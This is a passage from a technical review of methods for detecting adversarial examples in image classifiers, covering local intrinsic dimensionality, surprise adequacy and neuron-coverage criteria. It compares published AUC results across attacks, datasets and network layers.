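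"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" used 20 neighbours for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN, the values that gave the highest average AUC across the attacks tested. Performance was less sensitive to the number of neighbours than the performance of kernel density estimation was to its bandwidth. Small minibatches reduce computation but make the estimates less stable, and using batches of 1,000 raised the best AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

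With such small batches, the neighbourhood is not very local. A hundred CIFAR-10 images include about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of any image must come from at least two classes. In a late layer, where classes form separate clusters, a typical clean image might have ten neighbours at a distance of 1 and ten at 10, which gives an LID estimate of 0.9. An image between two clusters might have ten neighbours at 5 and ten at 6, which gives an estimate of 11. If an attack pushes the image deep into the wrong cluster, the estimate can return to 0.9. So in late layers, LID may partly measure whether an image is between classes.

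As printed, the algorithm also compares each adversarial image with a batch that contains the clean image it came from, which a detector in use would not have. The two images have almost the same activations in an early layer, so the distance between them is tiny, and a single tiny distance can change the estimate drastically. For example, replacing distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 with 0.1, 3, 3.5 and 3.8 lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 1.0. The effect on the published scores depends on whether the code leaves out the clean image, which the algorithm does not specify.

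### Results on five attacks

The table gives the AUC of Ma and colleagues' detector. In the first three rows they trained it on the attack they were testing, and in the last row only on FGSM.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.969 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.922 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| SVHN | 0.976 | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.976 |
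| CIFAR-10, trained on FGSM | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.933 |

LID's advantage over the older measures varied considerably. Its AUC was 0.969 against FGSM on MNIST, compared with 0.824 for density and uncertainty combined. Against BIM-a on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.825, barely above the 0.816 for uncertainty alone.

On CIFAR-10, the detector separated Carlini-Wagner images far better than FGSM images, even though the Carlini-Wagner changes were smaller, with an average $L_2$ size of 0.37 compared with 2.74 for FGSM. The noisy images may be part of the reason. Ma and colleagues matched the noise to the attack, so the noisy images that the detector had to classify as non-adversarial had seven times as much noise in the FGSM test as in the Carlini-Wagner test, and may have had unusual activations too.

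An LID detector trained only on FGSM examples had an AUC of at least 0.82 on every other attack tested. Ma and colleagues concluded that different attacks produce regions with similar dimensional properties. But a density-based detector transferred almost as well to Carlini-Wagner images, with an AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.933 for LID.

### Deeper networks and other attacks

FGSM had been the hardest attack for LID to detect on CIFAR-10, and Carlini-Wagner one of the easiest, but the order reversed when Lee and colleagues tested LID on deeper networks. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper found the same reversal on wide ResNets, which have more neurons in each layer (*Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, 2022).

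| Study | Network | Dataset | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 0.824 | 0.825 (a), 0.998 (b) | not tested | 0.989 |
| Lee and colleagues | DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.851 | 0.801 |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 0.720 | 0.787 |
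| Lorenz and colleagues | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.969 | 0.947 | 0.912 |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.607 | 0.563 |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Wide ResNet | ImageNet | 0.891 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.620 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the two datasets with many classes, Lorenz and colleagues' LID detector did little better than chance against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Its AUC against AutoAttack was 0.992 on CIFAR-100 and 1.000 on ImageNet. An attack that is better at fooling the network is therefore not necessarily harder to detect.

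The performance of LID also depends on which layers it uses. On the CIFAR-10 wide ResNet, its AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.812 with the convolutional layers that an earlier study used, and 0.988 with the last ReLU output of each block.

Detectors transferred between attacks much less well than Ma and colleagues had found. On Lee and colleagues' ResNet for CIFAR-100, a detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 0.558 against BIM, compared with 0.969 for one trained on BIM. On Lorenz and colleagues' wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, a detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of almost exactly 0.500 against each of the five other attacks.

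An AUC so close to 0.5, with hardly any variation between runs, suggests that the detector was giving nearly all images the same score. The LID estimates still contained useful information. When Lorenz and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, the average AUC on the same task rose to 0.770. Average accuracy was still only 58.5%, because the threshold learned from FGSM images did not work well for images from the other attacks.

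On ImageNet, the logistic regression detector trained on DeepFool had an AUC of 0.000 against AutoAttack, so it gave every adversarial image a lower adversarial score than every clean one. The two attacks evidently shifted the detector's weighted sum of LID estimates in opposite directions relative to clean images.

### Attack confidence

Ma and colleagues tested the Carlini-Wagner attack at its default confidence, $\kappa = 0$. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, used the same networks and raised $\kappa$ in steps to 40. The attack remained fixed, and they gave the defender an advantage by training a separate detector for each setting on examples made at that setting. They then trained another detector on a mixture of examples from all five settings.

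These are the results for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10:

| Confidence ($\kappa$) | AUC, trained on the same $\kappa$ | Share detected | AUC, trained on the mixture | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% | 0.842 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% | 0.832 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% | 0.822 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43% | 0.820 | 44% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% | 0.821 | 42% |

As confidence rose, the share of attacks detected fell from 89% to 40%, although the AUC never dropped below 0.82. These results are compatible because, by the earlier conversion, an AUC of 0.829 corresponds to detecting about 38% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Lu and colleagues do not give their detectors' false-positive rate, so the detection rates do not show how much of the decline a lower threshold could recover.

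The decline fits the idea that LID partly detects images lying between classes, since a more confident attack moves the image further into the wrong class. On MNIST, detection fell from 59% at $\kappa = 0$ to 31% at $\kappa = 30$ but recovered to 49% at $\kappa = 40$, perhaps because the most confident attacks had begun to push activations beyond the range of natural digits. Lu and colleagues did not examine this explanation.

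Training on mixed confidence levels made detection worse where it had been good. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate at $\kappa = 0$ fell from 89% to 45%. From $\kappa = 20$ upwards it hardly changed, rising by about a percentage point at the top two settings. The mixture included five times as many adversarial examples, so a shortage of data probably isn't the cause. A more plausible explanation is that logistic regression uses a single set of weights for the layers, and the weights that detect low-confidence attacks may not work for high-confidence ones. On MNIST, mixed training lowered detection at almost every setting.

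Lu and colleagues also found that images made with the EAD attack were harder to detect than Carlini-Wagner images, even without high confidence. EAD extends the Carlini-Wagner attack by adding a penalty on the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. This penalty favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels. At $\kappa = 0$ on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on EAD images caught 43% or 65% of them, depending on how the attack chose its final image. The corresponding figure for Carlini-Wagner was 89%.

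### Examples made on another network

An attacker without access to a network can make adversarial examples on a different one and hope that they transfer. Lu and colleagues also tested the detector on such examples. They again trained it on the same attack and confidence, but with examples made on the network it was protecting. On CIFAR-10, it flagged only 1% of the Carlini-Wagner examples from the other network at $\kappa = 0$ and 18% at $\kappa = 40$.

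Most of those misses were harmless because the images did not fool the protected network, which still classified 96% of the transferred images correctly at $\kappa = 0$ and 84% at $\kappa = 40$. A better measure is the share of images that both fooled the network and escaped the detector. From Lu and colleagues' figures, that share is about 4% for $\kappa = 0$ and 10% for $\kappa = 40$, or 19% for one version of EAD at $\kappa = 40$.

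The MNIST results are more damaging. At $\kappa = 40$, the protected network classified only 5% of the transferred Carlini-Wagner digits correctly, and the detector flagged 36% of them. About 61% of the images therefore were misclassified and escaped detection. The share for EAD was about 68%.

### Keeping the separate distances

LID reduces the distances at each layer to one number, and different sets of distances can give the same number. Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the same LID as neighbours at 1.5, 2, 2 and 4, because LID is computed from the sum of the distances' logarithms and the largest distance, and both sets have the same product and the same largest distance. An adversarial image and a clean one can therefore have the same LID even when their individual distances would distinguish them.

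Lorenz and colleagues' own method, multiLID, keeps the logarithm for each neighbour as a separate feature. With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, an image has 260 features instead of 13. A random forest trained on these features had an AUC and an F1 score of 100% against all six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The original LID had an AUC of 0.563 against one of those attacks, Carlini-Wagner, on CIFAR-100. Logistic regression on the multiLID features did nearly as well as the random forest.

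In these experiments, most of the overlap came from averaging the distances rather than from the activations. However, if the reference batches contained the clean originals, as in Ma and colleagues' algorithm, the distance to the nearest neighbour could have revealed many adversarial images. Lorenz and colleagues also trained and tested each detector on one attack with constant settings, and their detectors failed to transfer between some pairs of attacks, such as FGSM and Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet. They do not claim to have solved the problem, and they write that detectors still need testing against attackers who try to disguise their examples.

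### Adaptive attacks and newer models

Ma and colleagues added LID to the Carlini-Wagner objective, and the attack failed at least 95.7% of the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later reported adversarial examples that an LID detector classified as clean 97% of the time, almost as often as it did unaltered images.

Researchers still use LID on newer kinds of model. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) measures it layer by layer in two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, and compares adversarial noise with harmless noise at matched levels. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision-language models, which represent pictures and captions so that the two can be compared directly.

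LID detected fixed attacks on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, very well. With CLIP's ResNet version, its AUC was at least 0.993 on all five image classification datasets. It was weaker on ALBEF, which has an additional component for combining images and text. When the attack targeted the combined representation, LID had an AUC of 0.788 on ImageNet, and catching 95% of attacks meant also flagging 68% of clean inputs.

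Simpler measures often matched or beat LID. When an attack targeted only ALBEF's image representation, LID had an AUC of 0.919 on ImageNet, compared with 0.986 for the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours and 0.999 for the Mahalanobis distance.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested detection against adaptive attacks that took the LID score into account, using the task of matching pictures with captions. For the ResNet version of CLIP, the AUC for an image attack fell from 0.985 to 0.838 on Flickr30k and from 0.995 to 0.931 on COCO, both collections of captioned photographs. For the vision transformer version, it fell from 0.994 to 0.316 on Flickr30k and from 1.000 to 0.838 on COCO.

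Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that their detectors remain reliable under adaptive attack, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.316. In a few tests on ALBEF and a similar model, TCL, the adaptive attack was easier to detect than the fixed one. But the adaptive tests on those models used half the batch size and half as many neighbours, so part of the difference may come from the settings. Average neighbour distance was less robust than LID in most comparisons, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.74 against attacks adapted to it.

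## Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how much an input's activation trace differs from those of the training data. Kim and colleagues designed it to help software testers judge whether a set of test inputs is varied enough, whereas Feinman and colleagues and Ma and colleagues built their measures to catch attacks. Kim and colleagues argue that a good test set ranges from images much like the training data to very different ones, including adversarial examples. Familiar images alone will expose few errors, but extremely strange ones may be irrelevant to the system, as a traffic sign is to a classifier of animal photographs.

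### Likelihood and distance

The likelihood-based form (LSA) turns kernel density into a measure of rarity:

$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\ln \hat f\big(\alpha(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha(x)$ is the image's activation trace in one chosen layer, and $\hat f$ is the average of Gaussian curves centred on the traces of training images with the same predicted class. Halving the density adds 0.69 to the score. Taking the logarithm does not change the order of the densities, so LSA should miss much the same attacks as Feinman and colleagues' density score. Kim and colleagues leave out neurons whose activations hardly vary, and set the width of the curve by Scott's rule, a standard formula that narrows the curve as the number of data points grows.

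The distance-based form (DSA) uses only two training images. The first, $x_a$, is the one nearest to $x$ among those with the same predicted class. The second, $x_b$, is the one nearest to $x_a$ among all the other classes. The score is the ratio

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\|}.$$

Dividing by the second distance gives the same departure a higher score where two classes are close together. If an image is 2 units from its nearest neighbour, its score is 0.2 when the next class is 10 units away and 1 when that class is 2 units away. DSA needs classes, so it does not suit a network that predicts a number, such as a steering angle. LSA works for these networks as well as for classifiers.

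### An unsurprising adversarial example

Suppose a layer has one neuron. Training images of cats produce activations of 0, 1 and 2, training images of dogs produce 10, 11 and 12, and the network labels anything above 6 a dog. With a Gaussian curve of standard deviation 1, three new images of cats get these scores:

| Image | Activation | Network's label | LSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual clean cat | 4 | cat | 3.9 | 0.25 |
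| Adversarial cat, just past the boundary | 6.5 | dog | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Adversarial cat, deep among the dogs | 11.2 | dog | 1.2 | 0.02 |

The clean cat is 2 units from the nearest training cat, which is 8 units from the nearest dog, so its DSA is 2/8. The last image is only 0.2 units from a training dog, which is 9 units from the nearest cat, so its DSA is 0.2/9. It is less surprising than the clean cat under both forms of surprise adequacy, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag the clean cat. If the attack pushed the activation to 20, beyond all the dogs, DSA would rise to 0.8.

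A single outlier in the training data can also make DSA miss an adversarial example. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) points out that an input close to a noisy training image looks unsurprising when it should not. If the network had labelled one unusual training image, with an activation of 6.4, as a dog, the adversarial cat at 6.5 would have a DSA of 0.02 instead of 0.44. LSA averages over the whole class, so one outlier among thousands of images usually affects it less.

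### Surprise coverage

To rate a whole test set, the tester picks a range of surprise scores and divides it into $n$ equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test input's score. Suppose there are ten buckets between 0 and 2, and four images have scores of 0.1, 0.15, 0.5 and 1.3. The first two scores share a bucket, so the four scores fall in three of the ten buckets and coverage is 30%.

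An adversarial example with a score of 0.9 would raise coverage to 40%. One with a score of 0.12 would add nothing, even if it exposed a serious error, because clean images already fill its bucket. A harmless but odd photograph with a score of 0.9 would raise coverage as much as the first adversarial example.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that adding a test should never lower coverage, that the order of the tests should not matter, and that coverage should have a known maximum. Counting buckets meets all three conditions. But surprise has no natural upper limit, so the maximum depends on where the tester ends the range, and scores outside the range don't add to coverage. Each image fills at most one bucket, so covering 1,000 buckets takes at least 1,000 images.

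The original range started at zero, but LSA is negative wherever the density exceeds 1, so the most familiar images could fall outside the range. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023), an extended version of the 2018 paper, lets the tester choose the lower limit too. Its range for LSA on MNIST was −180 to 2,000.

### Results by attack and layer

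In the 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise separates clean images from adversarial images made by five fixed attacks. For each attack, they trained a logistic regression classifier on the surprise scores of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, then tested it on 9,000 of each. With DSA computed over all neurons, the AUC was between 0.970 and 0.994 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.717 against BIM-b to 0.928 against Carlini-Wagner. They could not compute LSA over all neurons because the density calculation lost too much numerical precision.

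They then computed both forms for single layers. The table gives the AUC at the first and last hidden layers they tested.

| Dataset | Form | Layer | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LSA | first | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.995 |
| | LSA | last | 0.933 | 0.817 | 0.867 | 0.945 | 0.380 |
| | DSA | first | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.994 |
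| | DSA | last | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSA | first | 0.729 | 0.616 | 0.633 | 0.769 | 0.740 |
| | LSA | last | 0.593 | 0.527 | 0.996 | 0.733 | 0.622 |
| | DSA | first | 0.650 | 0.623 | 0.616 | 0.739 | 0.791 |
| | DSA | last | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.945 |

On MNIST, the first layer separated adversarial examples from natural inputs almost perfectly for every attack. One likely reason is that handwritten digits have plain black backgrounds, so even faint changes stand out before the network has processed the image much. The first layer did far worse on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such background.

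No single layer was best for detecting every attack on CIFAR-10. With LSA, the AUC against FGSM peaked at 0.933 in the first pooling layer and fell to 0.593 in the last hidden layer. Between the same two layers, the AUC against BIM-b rose from 0.633 to 0.996. BIM-a, which stops as soon as the network misclassifies the input, was hard to detect at every layer. Its AUC never exceeded 0.627 with LSA or 0.714 with DSA. By the earlier conversion, an AUC of 0.714 means catching only about 20% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate.

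The lowest AUC in the table is 0.380, for LSA against Carlini-Wagner in the last layer of the MNIST network. Kim and colleagues explain that these adversarial examples were less surprising than the clean images, but their plot of the sorted scores shows the two curves crossing, so neither group was consistently more surprising. They repeated the measurement in their 2023 extension. The AUC was 0.336 when they dropped the eight least variable of the layer's 128 neurons and 0.689 when they kept all 128. Reversing the direction of the scores in the first run would give 0.664, almost the same as in the second. The scores probably overlapped about equally in the two runs, with the classifier learning opposite directions from them.

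In 2018, Kim and colleagues concluded that DSA benefits from deeper layers. The extension of their study, which added networks for SVHN and CIFAR-100, did not support this conclusion. The deepest layer gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 combinations of network, form of surprise adequacy and attack. Across all layers, 15 of the 736 results had an AUC below 0.5.

### The Mahalanobis and LID forms

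Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) introduced the Mahalanobis form (MDSA) in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, during a project with the carmaker Hyundai on a network that labels every pixel of a driving scene as road, lane marking, vehicle and so on. LSA compares each new trace with every stored trace of its class, which is slow when every pixel has a trace. MDSA replaces the stored traces with their average and covariance matrix, and its score is the Mahalanobis distance from that average. Unlike Lee and colleagues' detector, the per-class version of MDSA gives each class its own covariance matrix and, for a classifier, measures the distance from the average of the predicted class, which may not be the nearest average.

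The 2023 extension compared the three forms at one chosen layer per network. These are the AUCs with all the layer's neurons included:

| Dataset | Form | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LSA | 0.899 | 0.789 | 0.854 | 0.957 | 0.689 |
| | DSA | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.968 |
| | MDSA | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.935 | 0.954 | 0.859 |
| SVHN | LSA | 0.919 | 0.807 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.939 |
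| | DSA | 0.910 | 0.813 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.964 |
| | MDSA | 0.915 | 0.806 | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSA | 0.607 | 0.542 | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.503 |
| | DSA | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.656 | 0.827 | 0.799 |
| | MDSA | 0.653 | 0.545 | 0.993 | 0.633 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSA | 0.687 | 0.530 | 0.619 | not tested | 0.897 |
| | DSA | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.601 | not tested | 0.856 |
| | MDSA | 0.685 | 0.530 | 0.624 | not tested | 0.882 |

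The three forms performed almost equally on SVHN but very differently on CIFAR-10. There, LSA and MDSA were close to chance against BIM-a and Carlini-Wagner but nearly perfect against BIM-b, the attack on which DSA did worst. LSA and MDSA also ranked the CIFAR-10 images similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between LSA and DSA was only 0.10.

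Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it takes the least computation. But it is a weak default for detecting adversarial examples, since it had the highest AUC in only two of the 19 comparisons in the table.

Scores on CIFAR-100 were low partly because many attacks failed. The network labelled 44.4% of the BIM-a images correctly, compared with 50.5% of clean images, so in many cases the attack had not changed the network's prediction. The network mislabelled every Carlini-Wagner image, and all three forms separated these from clean images fairly well.

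A later variant, DeepLID, combines surprise with LID. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes how it uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, then estimates the LID of their activations. One of its two coverage criteria counts filled buckets over the whole range of scores, and the other counts only filled buckets with high scores. The second does not count an adversarial example whose LID has returned to a normal level, as can happen when an attack moves the input deep into the wrong class.

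### What attacks add to coverage

Kim and colleagues tested how surprise coverage responds to attacks by starting with the ordinary test images and adding 1,000 adversarial examples from each attack in turn. The table shows how many of 1,000 buckets each group newly filled in the 2023 CIFAR-10 experiments, along with the AUCs at the same layer.

| Attack, in order of addition | LSA: AUC | LSA: new buckets | DSA: AUC | DSA: new buckets |
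|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.607 | 45 | 0.711 | 32 |
| BIM-a | 0.542 | 10 | 0.709 | 8 |
| BIM-b | 0.996 | 391 | 0.656 | 98 |
| JSMA | 0.639 | 6 | 0.827 | 13 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.503 | 5 | 0.799 | 4 |

The network misclassified nearly 98% of the Carlini-Wagner images, yet adding 1,000 of them filled only five new LSA buckets and no new MDSA buckets. A tester relying on these scores would conclude that the images added almost nothing to the test set. The order of addition explains part of this, because earlier attacks had already filled many buckets. But the BIM-a images were added second and still filled only ten new buckets.

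In the DSA columns, BIM-b had the lowest AUC but filled the most new buckets. Coverage depends on how widely the scores spread, so a few extreme images can raise it a lot even if most of the group has ordinary scores. A thousand images with nearly identical scores would fill only one or two buckets, even if every score were higher than any clean image's. A rise in surprise coverage therefore does not show that an attack's activations are generally distinguishable from natural ones.

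### Computing cost and repeatability

DSA is slow to compute because it compares every test image with the whole training set. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the original code and cut the time for 10,000 MNIST images from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds on a laptop. They also found that DSA could detect adversarial examples using only a third of the training images, with less than 1% loss in performance. Choosing those images at random worked about as well as two more elaborate methods, one favouring unsurprising images and the other removing near-duplicates.

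For ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, both LSA and MDSA took more than four hours in the 2023 experiments. Around 70% of that time was spent running the training images through the network, a step that a faster formula would still require. Using a tenth of the images reduced MDSA's time to 26 minutes, but the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.75 with the ranking from all the images.

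On CIFAR-100, a tenth of the training set was too little. MDSA's correlation with the full ranking fell to 0.64, and LSA produced no usable result. The sample contained about 50 images per class, and the layer had 64 neurons. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than neurons has no inverse, which probably explains both failures.

Surprise scores also vary between networks that differ only in the randomness of their training. Weiss and colleagues trained the same MNIST network 100 times and attacked each copy with FGSM. The average AUC was 0.971 for DSA and 0.924 for LSA, close to the original results for the last hidden layer. But LSA's AUC ranged from 0.882 to 0.963. By the earlier conversion, a defender would catch about 51% of attacks with the worst copy and about 81% with the best, at a 5% false-positive rate. Weiss and colleagues advise averaging LSA over several trained copies.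 The width of the Gaussian curve also affected the average result and how much it varied.

All these forms require the training data, which someone testing another organisation's network may not have. In *DANDI*, Kim and Yoo replace that data with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They report that the resulting scores prioritised test inputs as effectively as scores computed from the real training data.

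### Novelty, error or attack

Surprise measures how novel an input is relative to the training data. Testers want it to predict errors, and for clean images it does so to some extent. In the 2023 experiments, every classifier, including the one for ImageNet, was less accurate on more surprising test images. Kim and colleagues relied on this link in the Hyundai project, where they used surprise to decide which images needed labels. Labelling one second of driving video by hand costs roughly $300 to $600 at public prices, and their method saved up to half the labelling cost with little loss of accuracy in the evaluation.

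Novelty can also come from changes unrelated to an attack. Some of the most surprising images in a test of a steering network were barely distorted but had a brownish tinge that was rare in its training data. Weiss and colleagues also tested digits altered in realistic ways, such as by changing the contrast. DSA separated these images from ordinary digits with an average AUC of 0.835, and LSA did so with an average of 0.779, so a detector that treated surprise as a sign of attack would flag many of them.

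The CIFAR-100 results suggest that surprise can measure more than whether the network misclassified an image. The network misclassified 49.5% of the clean images and all the Carlini-Wagner images. A score that measured only misclassification would be the same for every misclassified image, and its AUC would be 0.75. LSA's AUC was 0.897. Even if LSA perfectly separated the adversarial images from the correctly classified clean ones, it must also have ranked adversarial and misclassified clean images correctly in at least 79% of pairs.

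LSA failed at both tasks on CIFAR-10. The network misclassified nearly all the Carlini-Wagner images but only 18% of the clean ones, and LSA's AUC at the chosen layer was 0.503, about the same as random guessing. An image can be adversarial and wrongly labelled without being surprising, as in the example of the cat whose activations lie deep among those of dogs. The 2019 survey *Machine Learning Testing* had already called for research on how surprise relates to adversarial examples and to natural errors.

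In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise could guide retraining. They retrained networks on 100 adversarial examples chosen from different ranges of surprise. On MNIST, with surprise measured by DSA and adversarial examples generated by FGSM, choosing from the full range raised accuracy on the adversarial images to 27.7%, compared with 15.6% when choosing from the lowest quarter. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons, and they concluded that surprise could guide retraining.

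The extension's conclusions were more cautious. The full range did better in 39 of 66 comparisons, but the differences were usually small and followed no consistent pattern across attacks and forms. Kim and colleagues now advise against using surprise alone to choose images for retraining. A high score means that the training data contained little like the image, but other images may improve the network more.

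## Neuron coverage and the ranking of test inputs

Surprise coverage rates a test set by a score computed from whole activation traces. Most other coverage criteria are computed from neurons one at a time, much as code coverage records whether each statement in a program has run. Under these criteria, an adversarial example adds coverage only if it puts some neuron into a state that no earlier test produced. It may not do so even when its whole activation trace is unlike that of any clean image.

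Testers also use activations to rank unlabelled inputs, so that people first label the ones the network is most likely to get wrong. A ranking method has to predict the network's mistakes, whether or not an attack caused them.

### From neuron coverage to top-k coverage

The testing tool DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage in 2017. It is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. If $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, then for a test set $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$,

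$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

A 2018 paper, DeepGauge, added finer criteria. Three of them define each neuron's normal range as the range from its lowest to its highest activation on the training images.

| Criterion | What the tester counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | sections that some test input reaches, after cutting each neuron's normal range into $k$ equal sections | $k$ times the number of neurons |
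| Boundary coverage | neurons that exceed their range, plus neurons that fall below it | twice the number of neurons |
| Strong-activation coverage | neurons that exceed their range | the number of neurons |
| Top-k coverage | neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for some test input | the number of neurons |
| Top-k patterns | different combinations of top-$k$ neurons across the layers | not divided |

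Some neuron coverage measures cannot reach 100% in practice. For example, a ReLU neuron whose lowest training activation is zero cannot fall below its training range, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% in a network made only of such neurons.

### An adversarial example that adds no coverage

Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, each with a normal range from 0 to 10. The tester cuts each range into five sections, uses a threshold of 2 for neuron coverage, and sets $k = 1$ for the top-k criteria. The test set contains three clean images, and the tester then adds an adversarial one.

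| Image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean dog | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Clean bird | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Adversarial image | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The clean images already give neuron coverage of 100%, because each neuron's activation exceeds 2 at least once. The images reach nine of the 15 sections, so k-multisection coverage is 60%. Each neuron is the most active for some image, so top-k coverage is also 100%. Boundary and strong-activation coverage are both zero.

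None of these figures changes when the tester adds the adversarial image, because it has the same values for A and C as the cat and the same value for B as the dog. But it is the only image on which A and B are both above 5, so a detector that used the two neurons together could identify it. Counting patterns with $k = 2$ would also detect it, since no clean image has A and B as its two most active neurons.

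An ordinary but overexposed photograph of a bird, with activations of 5, 3 and 11, would raise strong-activation coverage from zero to 33% and boundary coverage to 17%, even if the network labelled it correctly. The misclassified input in this example raises neither measure.

An adversarial example adds nothing to neuron coverage or k-multisection coverage if its activation on each neuron, taken separately, overlaps with those of clean images. Different clean images can match it on different neurons. This condition is much weaker than the one for defeating a detector, which also requires the combination of activations to be ordinary.

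Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) make a similar argument in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, using a network with two neurons in its last hidden layer. Images of the digit 1 are enough to activate both neurons, so neuron coverage reaches its maximum before the tester tries any other digit. They add that comparing a neuron to a program statement is misleading, because a neuron below the threshold can still affect the prediction, whereas a statement that does not run has no effect.

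### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

Dong and colleagues tested whether networks with higher coverage are more robust, using 100 networks and 25 metrics, eight of them coverage criteria. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with FGSM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. They then retrained each network three times, each time adding the adversarial examples from a different attack. The experiments took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

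They measured robustness with the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates a lower limit on the size of the change needed to fool a network on a given image, so higher is better. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in input, so lower is better.

Neuron coverage correlated negatively with CLEVER robustness scores, with a Kendall's tau between −0.16 and −0.29. Kendall's tau compares networks in pairs. Without ties, a value of −0.29 means that in about 65% of pairs, the network with higher coverage had the lower CLEVER score. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and the likelihood-based form of surprise also correlated negatively with CLEVER scores. The only positive correlation was a weak one for strong-activation coverage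 on CIFAR-10.

These correlations compare networks rather than test sets, because Dong and colleagues measured coverage with the same ordinary test images for every network trained on a dataset. A network may have high coverage only because its design makes more of its neurons active. The results therefore show that coverage is a poor indicator of which network is robust, but they don't show whether a test set with higher coverage finds more errors. The correlations also varied with the type of network, and GoogLeNet models often gave the opposite result to the others.

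Dong and colleagues' retraining experiment is closer to what a tester would do. For each network, they measured how much coverage rose when they added adversarial examples to the test images, and how much robustness changed after retraining on examples from the same attack. Larger gains in coverage did not correlate with larger gains in robustness. The only significant correlation, between top-k coverage and the CLEVER robustness score on CIFAR-10, was negative.

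They suggest that retraining a network is unlike fixing a software bug that a test has revealed. The fix changes only one part of the program, while retraining adjusts the whole network and may make it behave quite differently.

Some attacks added more coverage than others. Adversarial examples that gave the wrong class a larger lead in probability tended to raise k-multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage more. This fits the earlier evidence that an attack can push activations beyond their natural range if it continues well past the decision boundary. Attacks that stop near that boundary would then be the most likely to go undetected under these criteria.

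### Errors in regions already covered

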